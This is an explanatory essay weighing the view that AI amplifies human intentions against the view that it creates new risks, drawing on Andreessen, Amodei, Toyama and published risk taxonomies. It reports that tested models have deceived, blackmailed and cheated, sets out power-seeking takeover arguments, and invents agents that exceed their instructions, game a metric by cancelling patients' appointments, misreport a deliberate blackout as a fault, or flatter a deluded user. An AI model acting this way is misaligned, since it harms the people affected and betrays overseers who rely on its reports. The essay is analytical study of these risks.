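# Does AI Mainly Amplify Human Intentions or Create New Risks?

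## The dispute and the words needed to follow it

Almost everyone who argues about artificial intelligence (AI) agrees that it can do harm, but they disagree about where the harm comes from. The amplification view is that AI mainly increases people's power to do what they already intend, good or bad, so its dangers are the old ones of malice and error. People who hold this view usually expect a good net effect (benefits minus harms, compared with a world without the AI in question), since most people mean well. The new-risk view is that AI also creates serious dangers that existing human intentions do not explain.

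An invented case shows how the same events can seem to support both views. A criminal gives an AI system one instruction, which is to get small companies to pay their suppliers' invoices into the criminal's account. The system looks up several thousand companies, works out from public records who supplies each one, and writes to the bookkeepers, imitating the real suppliers. It answers questions from bookkeepers who hesitate and, if they want a phone call, calls them using a copied voice. The criminal reads none of these exchanges and collects the money at the end of the week.

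People who hold the amplification view argue that invoice fraud is an old crime, and that the software helped someone who already wanted to steal do it faster. People who hold the new-risk view reply that no thief could have kept up several thousand patient, well-informed conversations at once. That would have taken a gang of hundreds, which would have been expensive to run and whose members might have quarreled or talked to the police. They conclude that nobody could have committed the fraud on that scale before, and that the scale is what makes it dangerous.

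The case changes if the user is an honest firm chasing its own unpaid bills. When polite reminders fail, the system starts posing as the customers' bank, which nobody asked it to do. There is no thief to blame, so people argue instead about whether the firm was careless, the developer sold a bad product, or something happened that neither description quite fits.

### Models, training and agents

The core of such a system is a model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

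Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They start with numbers that produce gibberish and let a training procedure adjust them. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing, and after each error the procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. During post-training, developers then give the model tasks and conversations and score the results, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers therefore choose the texts, tasks and scores, but not the numbers, and they cannot tell from the numbers everything the model will do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares the process to "growing" something more than to "building" it. He believes that pre-training leaves a model with a wide range of humanlike characters,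 from which post-training selects.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions by itself. It works in a loop. The model receives a goal and produces an action, such as a web search, an e-mail or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next action. The loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. This loop allowed the criminal in the invoice fraud to stop reading.

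The terms "misuse" and "misalignment" distinguish the thief's case from the honest firm's. Misuse is harm that a person does by using an AI system to carry out their intentions. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. "Pursues" describes behaviour here, as when a chess program pursues checkmate, and doesn't imply consciousness. The thief's fraud is misuse, while the system that poses as a bank for an honest firm may be a case of misalignment. Some feared harms involve neither. For example, millions could lose their jobs if every employer lawfully replaced its staff with software that worked as advertised.

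By late 2026 AI systems can do a great deal of skilled work. Models write most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei notes in another essay, on AI and politics. At a Federal Reserve conference in November, the head of the lending company Affirm said AI had made its engineers five times more productive, and the head of a large hospital group said transcription tools save some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). In the same month Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a weekly survey of the field, adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A week earlier, he had written that AI researchers of superhuman ability might or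 might not arrive within a year.

### The optimistic case: Andreessen

The best-known statement of the optimistic side is Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words published on 6 June 2023. Andreessen helped to create Mosaic, an early web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. He told an interviewer in June 2023 that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

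Andreessen starts from the claim that human intelligence improves nearly every outcome people care about, and that AI will augment it. He describes AI as a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He then takes up five fears:

- AI will kill us all.
- AI will ruin our society, through hate speech and misinformation.
- AI will take all our jobs.
- AI will cause crippling inequality.
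- AI will help bad people do bad things.

He rejects the first four, with a separate argument against each, and accepts the fifth, that AI will make the work of criminals, terrorists and hostile governments easier. Near the end he adds a danger that isn't on the list and ranks it above all the others, which is that China's government, and not the West, will come to dominate AI. Both of the dangers he accepts come from people with bad intentions. This makes the essay an unusually pure example of the amplification view, and many optimists would not go that far.

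Andreessen also earns money from AI. He ends the essay by promising that he and his firm, a16z, will back as many AI engineers as they can, and in 2026 the firm lists an investment announcement under his name for Cognition, an AI company. Ben Thompson, who broadly shares his opinion of AI, opened Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* by admitting he was wary of having venture capitalists as guests, because they tend to "talk one's book", or promote what they own. Andreessen raises the same suspicion about the other side, describing professional AI-risk researchers in the essay as "paid to be doomers". These financial interests don't settle whether anyone's arguments are sound.

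The core of his position is the same in 2026, but his tone is cooler. In May he presented AI more as "cognitive augmentation" than as a replacement for people, in Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*. In November he told the Federal Reserve conference that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by the size of AI's real effects. According to Brown, he argued that regulation and weak competition keep health care, education and housing from changing quickly, which would limit both job losses and productivity gains. The 2023 essay had already made the great boom conditional on letting AI spread and named those three sectors as the obstacle, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds. His influence, however, has grown. He now co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, and according to CSIS's *Beyond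 P(doom)* (2026) he advises the US president as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

Replies to Andreessen's essay came within weeks. The futurist Gerd Leonhard (2023) published one in June and by the 28th was pointing readers to others, including *Wired*'s "Marc Andreessen Is (Mostly) Wrong This Time" and Dwarkesh Patel's *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, which called it "obviously false" that people will completely control any system they build. Another venture investor's reply, Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, shares much of the enthusiasm but objects to Andreessen's statement that AI has no goals because it is not alive. The newsletter Disconnect instead treated the promised benefits as another round of Silicon Valley hype. Critics can therefore reject the essay for underrating what AI might do to us or for overrating what AI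 can do, and these two groups would agree on little else.

### The pessimists, and Amodei in between

People at the opposite extreme from Andreessen expect sufficiently capable AI to escape human control and, quite possibly, to end human life. Nate Soares, a prominent member of this group, discussed this view in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). A central topic was whether anyone can predict the behaviour of things that people have "grown" rather than "crafted".

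In one common form of the argument, developers train a model to reach many different goals in many different environments. Certain strategies help with nearly all of those goals, and acquiring power is one of them. The model therefore learns either a general preference for power or a habit of reasoning that leads it to seek power. Once it is capable enough, it seeks power in the real world, and people lose control as a side effect. No one has to intend this outcome, so the argument, if it works, is the strongest challenge to the amplification view.

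Amodei's position falls between the two camps. In an essay published in January 2026, he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as a human. He then lists five classes of risk that a national security adviser should fear from such a country.

1. Autonomy risks. The country may have aims of its own, and the means to impose them on everyone else.
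2. Misuse for destruction. The country follows instructions, and terrorists or other rogue actors put it to work.
3. Misuse for seizing power. A dictator or a company builds and controls the country, and uses it to dominate the world.
4. Economic disruption. The country is peaceful, but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth to an extreme degree.
5. Indirect effects. New technology arrives so quickly that the changes destabilise society.

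Both kinds of misuse need a human wrongdoer, and Andreessen would agree with much of that. The remaining classes of risk could cause harm even if nobody intended it. Amodei's position counts as mixed because he accepts the amplification view's account of some dangers but denies that it covers them all.

Amodei also rejects both extremes on autonomy risks. Some people say that a model trained to follow instructions cannot turn dangerous unprompted, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner can. He replies that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests. He objects that the pessimists mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that real models do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He argues instead that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will persist, and that some of what persists will be destructive.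 He thinks this makes catastrophe a real possibility, though not inevitable or even probable, and that humanity's odds are good if it acts "decisively and carefully".

Amodei's essay did not persuade pessimists. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not engage with their actual arguments and writes as though progress would more or less stop at the level of the AI "geniuses" he describes. Readers made a related point in comments on a copy of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong. One argued that an AI system with no tendency to seek power would be too weak for the work people want from it, or that somebody else could then build a stronger system that had this tendency.

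Amodei has a commercial interest too, because Anthropic sells the technology he warns about. It is not obvious which way that interest would bias him. Quartz called him a billionaire "begging society to impose restraints on a technology his company is racing to sell", and noted that Anthropic released a product update for Claude on the day the essay appeared.

### What follows for policy

Andreessen's proposals follow from the view that the danger lies in what people intend, so governments should watch the people. He argues that hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, which the state should prevent and prosecute, and that it should ban any new harmful uses that appear. He wants defenders to have the best AI available for computer security, protection against disease and catching terrorists. To counter faked videos, he suggests that people use cryptographic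 signatures to prove a recording is genuine. He asks for no special duties on the companies that train models, and wants the West to build AI as fast as it can.

If some of the danger arises in training, or from the speed and scale of deployment, prosecuting users won't address it, and the natural targets for regulation are developers. A government might require them to test models before release and publish the results. Stricter rules might limit what they can build, or how quickly. Amodei asks for the milder measures. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* highlights transparency legislation and export controls among his proposals. Amodei warns that regulation often backfires and should impose no more burden than necessary. He favours limited rules while evidence accumulates, but sees a "decent chance" that much stronger action will become necessary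 later. Many pessimists think that would come too late and want to slow development now.

Each policy does harm if the other view is right. Andreessen fears that established companies will capture any new regulator and use it to shut out competitors. He cites the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the banks that were "too big to fail" grew even larger. Those on the other side fear relying on a law that applies only once there is a culprit, because there may never be one, or the first instance may already be a catastrophe.

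Open-weight models also make it harder in practice to regulate developers. Anyone can download and run these models' parameters, so after release the developer no longer controls who uses the model or with what safeguards. Andreessen makes a similar point when he says AI, unlike plutonium, is only "math and code" and will be everywhere. A LessWrong reader who liked Amodei's essay considered it a major problem that the essay never mentions open models, and argued that nearly all the defences it recommends would fail if powerful ones circulated freely.

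## What it means to say that AI amplifies human intentions

People usually summarize the amplification view by saying that AI makes people better at what they were going to do anyway. This can mean three different things, and it is possible to believe one without the others.

- The origin claim: every harm that AI does begins with someone's intention.
- The symmetry claim: AI strengthens good and bad intentions equally.
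- The optimism claim: since most people mean well, the net effect is good.

Andreessen's essay for a16z comes close to making all three claims. His insistence that people own and control AI is a strong form of the origin claim, and he moves from there to enormous benefits by arguing that intelligence improves nearly everything. But his examples, such as managing complex tasks, making financial decisions and running businesses, are mostly outcomes for the smart people themselves. A fraudster who gets better at managing complex tasks also benefits, at the expense of the victims.

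Other people accept only some of these claims. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about AI exterminating humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill each other. This is a weaker version of the origin claim, since it attributes most of the danger to people rather than all of it, and it doesn't imply anything about the net effect. Franzen also believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. That argument falls outside the amplification view. Someone who thinks of AI as a mere tool can't use it, because it depends on what the AI itself would value.

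The origin claim is about where harm starts, so it does not imply the symmetry claim, which is about how much a tool helps people with good and bad intentions. Suppose a shop starts selling a cheap device that opens any lock. Every burglary still begins with a burglar's intention, but the device helps burglars far more often than honest people, who need it only when they have lost their keys. Finding out how much a tool helps each side requires examining the tool itself.

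### Is technology neutral?

The origin claim closely resembles the philosophical thesis that technology is value-neutral. On this view, a knife is neither good nor bad, and only its uses deserve praise or blame, whether that is murdering someone or peeling an orange for a person who is starving. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, though it is popular with the public and with engineers. Heyndels notes that explicit defences are hard to find. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*.

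Pitt was arguing against a famous example from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner describes about two hundred overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Relying on a biography of the builder, Robert Moses, he argues that Moses chose the height to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from places like Jones Beach. Other scholars dispute the history, but philosophers still use the case because it clearly raises the question of whether, if the story is true, there is prejudice in the bridges or only in Moses.

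Pitt argues that the racism attributed to the overpass was only ever in Moses. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, if objects contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the objects. Second, people can't, so either the values aren't there or talk of them is figurative. Pitt asks readers to point to the value in the plans for an overpass. They can point to the number for its height, but the plans contain many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks any number in the plans as racist.

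Miller replies that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it. The low bridges would have worked so well because drivers didn't notice them. Miller proposes as a test that an object embodies a value if serving that value requires a particular physical feature and the feature has no other reasonable justification.

AI models seem to pass Miller's test. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. The training changes the model's parameters only to produce these refusals. Anyone who took up Pitt's challenge and searched the parameters would find only numbers, but a few requests would reveal the refusal. If that is right, an AI system carries some of its developer's preferences into every task, whatever its user intends.

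Still, the bridges barely weaken the origin claim. If Winner's history is correct, the builder, rather than the drivers, intended the harm. A defender of the origin claim only has to include designers among the people whose intentions matter.

Winner's tomato harvester is a harder case. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the plants, shook off the fruit and, in later versions, sorted it electronically. It lowered costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but its price was more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knows of nobody who thinks this was a plot, and two scholars of the controversy say explicitly that the inventors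 did not want to concentrate the industry.

The origin claim can be read in two ways. The weak reading requires only that people intended something when they built or used the machine. The harvester fits, since the researchers intended to build it and the growers who bought it intended to save money. But so does nearly anything that people do with machines, so this reading doesn't help a government decide where to look for trouble. The strong reading requires that somebody intended the harm itself, and the harvester is a counterexample. (Cheaper tomatoes may have been worth the losses, but that is a question about the net effect.) People who say that AI harms all come from human intentions often seem to slide between the weak reading, which is hard to deny, and the strong one, which sounds like a reason to concentrate on wrongdoers.

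Even if technology is neutral, the symmetry claim does not follow, because an object can contain no values and still suit some people and institutions much better than others. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which he argues is so lethal that it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command under any kind of government. A democracy and a dictatorship with opposite intentions may therefore build the same hierarchy around it.

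### Toyama's law of amplification

The best-developed theory of technology as an amplifier comes from Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India in 2005. In more than five years there, he worked on or oversaw more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poor communities. He told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that most succeeded as research but had no effect in the real world. Software did not remove the obstacles, which were missing education, dysfunctional or corrupt organisations, and leaders who didn't care.

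Toyama drew the law of amplification from this experience and set it out in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*. In the passage that Newport quotes in *Some Insights from a Geek's Heresy*, Toyama compares technology to a lever that "amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions". In an earlier paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies what people are willing and able to do rather than adding to it. If either the will or the ability is close to zero, so is the result, however good the technology.

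Technology therefore tends to widen gaps, and Toyama gives three mechanisms. The rich have better access, because equipment costs money to buy and maintain and companies design for customers who can pay. They also have more capacity to use what they get. Toyama asks readers to imagine an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village, each with a computer, an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The academic would easily raise more, thanks to education, confidence and well-connected friends. The third mechanism is motivation. In villages with a shared computer, young men mostly used it for games, films and pornography. Toyama doesn't blame them, since well-paid office workers also prefer entertainment after a long day, but the computers did little for development as a result.

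Toyama's main field evidence concerns telecentres, which are internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor areas to speed development. Supporters hoped they would bring schooling and medical care to villages, and one paper suggested they could double rural incomes. Most could not cover their running costs of more than $100 a month, and many closed within a few years. The few that did well nearly always had a capable, devoted person in charge. That fits the law but isn't strong evidence for it, because Toyama himself calls the telecentre research limited in rigour and scale, and it is easy to identify a devoted manager after a project has succeeded.

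A large experiment in Peru is better evidence. One Laptop per Child was a programme to give schoolchildren in developing countries their own computers. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a randomised trial of the programme in 531 rural primary schools for ten years. The pupils became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills did not improve, and there was no significant effect on whether they finished school or went to university. Teachers received some training but made little use of the laptops in class. Trials of computers in other schools have produced mixed results, with no effect in some and harm in others, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*.

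The Peruvian trial is evidence against the idea that handing out technology is enough. But it doesn't show that technology multiplies human ability, because laptops that were useless to everybody would have produced much the same result. Showing that requires evidence that the same technology helps more where people were already doing well. For this, Toyama relies on Mark Warschauer's research, which found that computers could improve teaching in well-run schools but did nothing, or did harm, in schools that struggled with the basics.

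None of this supports the optimism claim. Toyama starts from nearly the same premise as Andreessen, but his forecast is much gloomier, with the strong pulling further ahead of the weak. He also thinks good results depend on competence as well as good intentions, so a well-meaning but incompetent ministry would gain very little from better computers. In a summary of the law on his website, he writes that technology improves matters where people and institutions are both well-intentioned and capable, and does little or makes things worse where they are indifferent, dysfunctional or corrupt.

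Toyama has also applied the law to AI, in an essay in *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues. He writes that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and that face recognition helps careful police forces find suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. He expects employers to use AI to replace staff, as factory owners used earlier machines, unless law, culture and social norms stop them. Near the end of the essay, however, he says that humans have never before had to deal with something that can rival their intellect. That is hard to square with the comparison to a lever, which is useless to someone with no strength, because an AI system might supply some of the ability that its user lacks.

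### Capability, access and baselines

A formula from October 2026 helps to show what is at stake here. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the capability of a person who has AI assistance as

*effective capability = f(user's capability, AI's capability, outside access)*

Outside access means whatever the person and the system can reach, such as bank accounts, software tools, laboratories or other people's computers. The letter *f* stands for an unspecified rule that combines the three quantities. Nobody has fitted the formula to data, so it can't predict anything yet. It is still useful because the amplification view assumes one particular rule, and other rules are possible.

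In an invented example, a novice has a capability of 1 and an expert has a capability of 10. If AI multiplies capability by three, the novice reaches 3 and the expert 30, so the gap grows from 9 to 27. This is Toyama's law. If AI instead adds 20 to each, the novice reaches 21 and the expert 30. The gap is still 9, but the novice is now 21 times as capable as before. If AI does the whole job itself at a level of 20, both end up at 20 and the gap disappears.

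The choice of rule matters a great deal for misuse. If AI multiplies a person's competence, incompetent criminals remain fairly incompetent. That protects the public, because many people who want to do something terrible are bad at it. If the AI system supplies the competence, that protection weakens. The thief in the invoice fraud needed no talent for research or conversation, only a bank account and a system with access to e-mail and telephones. Restricting such access is therefore itself a safeguard. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a model's obedience can't be the safeguard, because an obedient model also carries out harmful instructions.

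How much AI amplifies a person's abilities, which researchers call "uplift", also depends on what the person would otherwise have used. Suppose someone can complete 10 steps of a difficult procedure alone, 40 with textbooks and a search engine, and 45 with an AI system. With AI, this person completes four and a half times as many steps as they would alone, but only an eighth more than they would with textbooks and a search engine. Both figures are true, so a company could cite the first to advertise its model or the second to reassure a regulator. For assessing danger, the sensible baseline is usually the best alternative the person could really have obtained. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly suggest comparing people who use AI with similar people who use conventional sources. They also warn that doing better on questions about laboratory work does not establish that someone would succeed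 in a laboratory.

The baseline also changes over time. If testers compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase may look small even when the total increase over several years is large. The difference can also be negative, because a user who trusts an unreliable model may do worse than one who had no help.

### Why equal amplification can still make things worse

The symmetry claim does not imply the optimism claim either, even if nearly everyone is good. An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why.

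In a hypothetical society of one million AI users, 999,990 are benign and each produces 1 unit of benefit. The other 10 are malicious, but causing harm takes a capability of 10, and three of them have a capability of 6 while the other seven have 2. A better AI system then doubles everyone's capability. Each benign user now produces 2 units of benefit. The three strongest malicious users rise to 12, above the threshold, and each does 500,000 units of harm. The other seven rise to 4 and still can't do any harm.

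| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from benign users | 999,990 | 1,999,980 |
| Malicious users over the threshold | 0 | 3 |
| Harm | 0 | 1,500,000 |
| Net effect | 999,990 | 499,980 |

The net benefit has fallen by half, even though every harm in the example began with a bad intention, AI strengthened everybody equally, and 99.999 per cent of the users meant well. It fell because benefit grew smoothly with capability, while harm stayed at zero and then jumped. This is a threshold effect, meaning a harm that becomes possible only once capability passes a certain level.

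Amplification is equal here in the sense people usually mean, which is that everyone gets the same tool. It is not equal if "equally" refers to results, since good results only doubled while bad results went from nothing to 1.5 million. But the claim that AI amplifies good and bad results equally already includes most of what the optimist wants to prove, so it needs its own evidence.

A better objection is that benign users have also become twice as capable, and some of them will work on defence. If they raise the threshold from 10 to 20, no malicious user crosses it and the net effect is 1,999,980, the best result possible. This objection is correct, and it shows why so much depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. The result also depends heavily on how many malicious users cross the threshold. With one, society ends up well ahead, at 1,499,980, but with two it ends up at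 999,980, which is 10 units worse than where it began. So an optimist who argues from the goodness of most people also needs to show either that no individual can do harm on this scale or that defences will keep up. One of these may well be true in many areas of life, but the number of good people isn't evidence for either.

### When the tool changes the intention

In the examples so far, people's intentions were fixed before they picked up the tool. Suppose instead that the owner of a struggling restaurant asks an AI system how to attract more customers, and its suggestions include a batch of false complaints about the restaurant across the street. The owner had never thought of this and hesitates, but reads the drafts, finds them convincing and posts them. The owner intends the harm by the time of posting, so the origin claim technically still holds, but when the conversation began the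 owner had no such intention for the system to amplify.

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller discusses, argues that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and that person's opponent into a potential victim, so neither the gun nor the shooter alone explains a shooting. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero and knowing that he would eventually fire it. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, but to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Tools can evidently change what people want, but not reliably, and not in everyone. Toyama cites broader evidence from research in which cable television empowered rural women in India, and from anthropological work suggesting that programmes with urban values shifted attitudes in the countryside. Those findings are hard to explain as television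 amplifying what viewers already intended.

A defender of the amplification view can answer that the restaurant owner did have an earlier intention, which was to get more customers. But nearly every restaurant owner has that harmless intention. If it counts as the source of the false complaints, then almost everybody has intentions that can lead to harm, and it is unclear what it means to say that most people mean well. The optimism claim also assumes that the number of well-meaning people does not depend on AI. If AI systems sometimes suggest bad ideas, or talk people out of them, that number depends partly on how those systems behave.

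### When the instruction says the wrong thing

In the other hard case, the human's intention is good. A hospital manager tells an agent to get the average wait on the clinic's list below 30 days. The agent compares two plans. Opening an evening clinic would bring the average down to 35 days, while cancelling the appointments of the patients who have waited longest would bring it down to 25. Only the second plan meets the target, so the agent cancels the appointments. The agent has followed the written instruction, but the manager wanted patients to be seen sooner, and those who had waited longest have now lost their appointments.

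This can happen without malice or consciousness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a process which selects actions by some criterion may favour harmful ones if the criterion leaves out the harm. Here the criterion was the average wait, which didn't include sick people who no longer had an appointment.

Proponents of the amplification view can call this human error, which seems reasonable in a simple case, since the manager should have ruled out cancellations. But every instruction leaves out almost everything its author cares about. This usually causes no trouble because a human assistant knows that patients are supposed to be treated. A badly worded target does limited damage with a weak AI system, because the system can find few ways to reach it. A stronger system can find many more, including ways the manager would never have thought to forbid. In such a case, greater capability widens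 the gap between what the manager asked for and what the manager wanted, whereas Toyama's lever was supposed to move things in the direction people want.

Greater capability could also help, since a system that understood hospitals better might realise what the manager meant and ask before cancelling anything. But an agent can understand the manager's wish without acting on it. Whether it acts on it depends a good deal on what its developer rewarded in training, and the manager's good intentions have no influence over that.

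## What makes a risk new

The invoice fraud and the cancelled hospital appointments both look like something new, but for different reasons. People who call an AI risk new may mean any of four things:

- Larger scale. The harm is familiar, but there is more of it, or it comes faster or more cheaply.
- Wider access. Amateurs can do something that used to require an expert or a government.
- A new causal path. The harm comes about by a route that did not exist before, often without anybody aiming at it.
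- A new source of goal-directed behaviour. Something other than a person picks actions because they lead to a result, and no person chose that result.

Larger scale is consistent with the view that AI mainly amplifies human intentions, since amplifiers make things larger. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an unusually clear example. In 2022, researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and changed only its scoring, so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX.

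The amplification view can also accept wider access, at least as a claim about where harm starts, because a new bioterrorist still has to want to kill people. But wider access weakens the optimism claim. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens, and they argue that the danger grows in proportion to that number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one capable person in a million would actually do it. Among 30,000 people the expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there is probably none. If AI raised the number of capable people to three million, the expected number would be three, although nobody's intentions had changed. (This assumes that amateurs lack only knowledge, and not laboratories or patience.)

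The two views overlap, since someone can expect AI to contribute to catastrophes and still hold a good part of the amplification view. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, treat bioterrorism as an old danger that AI makes worse. They trace biological warfare back to 1320 BCE and note that the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

A new causal path is harder to reconcile with the origin claim. It fits the weak reading but not the strong one, which requires that somebody intended the harm itself.

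The amplification view can't account for a new source of goal-directed behaviour. If software picks harmful actions that nobody asked for, as developers have already seen in tests, it isn't amplifying anyone's intention. Perhaps the best reply is that people have long lived with animals that have aims of their own, and when a guard dog bites the postman, the law holds the owner responsible. That is a sensible model for a system that its owner can understand and restrain, but it is less reassuring for one whose knowledge exceeds its owner's.

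### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 most analysts classed AI risks either as misuse or as accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out structural risk, where technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and enlarge a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

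Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that describing AI risks as misuse or accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off while under pressures that a better vision system would not have relieved. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

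Dafoe also co-wrote Google DeepMind's more recent version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) addresses severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. It groups risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI system is. In a mistake there is no adversary, and the system causes harm without knowing it. In structural risk the harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing only one of them would not have prevented it.

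Shah and colleagues sort risks by cause because different causes call for different remedies, even when the harm is the same. A blackout, for example, leaves people in the dark whatever caused it. In this table, the hacker and the neglected power line are based on their examples, and the other two cases are invented.

| Cause | How the blackout happens | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hacker uses an AI system to attack the grid | Restrict access, monitor use, protect the model from theft |
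| Misalignment | An agent with orders to cut costs knowingly disconnects an expensive district and reports a fault | Supervise training better, limit what the agent can control |
| Mistake | An agent overloads a power line, unaware that it needs maintenance | Test, introduce the system in stages, check its actions automatically |
| Structural risk | Competing suppliers all trim their reserves on AI advice, and a cold evening exhausts them | Set common rules for all suppliers |

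Vetting users would stop some hackers but wouldn't help with the neglected power line. Training an agent to be perfectly obedient would keep the district connected but wouldn't prevent the hacker's attack. The structural case is the hardest for a developer to fix. Shah and colleagues leave such risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also classifies risks by who or what bears the main responsibility, to find where intervention would work. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute accidents largely to organisations with poor safety cultures, citing Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle as precedents. This points to audits and managers who listen to bad news as a different remedy from better testing.

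None of these divisions separates risks cleanly. Shah and colleagues say theirs is "not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself outside the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Their definition of misuse also leaves a gap because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent. Taken literally, it excludes a government that builds its own AI system to persecute its citizens.

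### A test and four cases

A rough test for a new risk is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if everyone who built, supplied or used the system had got exactly what they intended. The test leaves out victims because the victims of a fraud, for example, never intend to lose their money.

If an AI system causes harm by doing something the people behind it did not intend, that suggests a mistake or misalignment. If the system did what they intended and at least one of them meant the harm, the case is misuse, which the amplification view explains well. If it did what they intended but none of them meant the harm, the risk is structural.

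Suppose an amateur with a grudge uses an AI system to make a pathogen, which would otherwise have taken years of training, and people die. This is misuse, because the amateur intended the deaths. But the developer presumably intended to sell an assistant that refuses such requests, and the attack would have failed if the assistant had refused. Because these intentions conflict, the test has to use the intention of the person who directed the act. The developer's failed safeguard is then a second cause, with its own remedy.

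A **stock-market flash crash** is a steep fall in prices that happens within minutes, typically because trading programs react to one another. Suppose 100 firms each have a program that sells shares once the price drops by 2 per cent, and each firm's sale lowers the price by a further 0.1 percentage points. If one large, unrelated sale lowers the price by 2 per cent, all 100 programs sell and the total fall reaches 12 per cent. Every program does what its owner wants and nobody wants a crash, so the risk is structural. Removing one firm would only reduce the fall to 11.9 per cent.

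However, the owners also hoped to sell before the price fell far. If they had all managed that, there would have been no crash, so the answer to the test would be no even though nothing malfunctioned. The test works here only if "what they meant to get" refers to how each owner wanted the program to behave, not to the result the owner hoped for.

A chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion without anyone intending harm. For example, a user suspects that the neighbours are sending coded messages through the wall. Over several weeks, the chatbot agrees, helps to decode them and praises the user's insight, until the user stops sleeping and going to work. This isn't misuse, because nobody meant the harm. The chatbot took the idea seriously, as the user wanted, but it didn't help the user find out what was happening next door, which the user also wanted. The developer may also have wanted both customers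 who enjoy the conversation and answers that are true. Whether the product failed or worked as designed depends on which of these wishes counts, and the test doesn't specify which.

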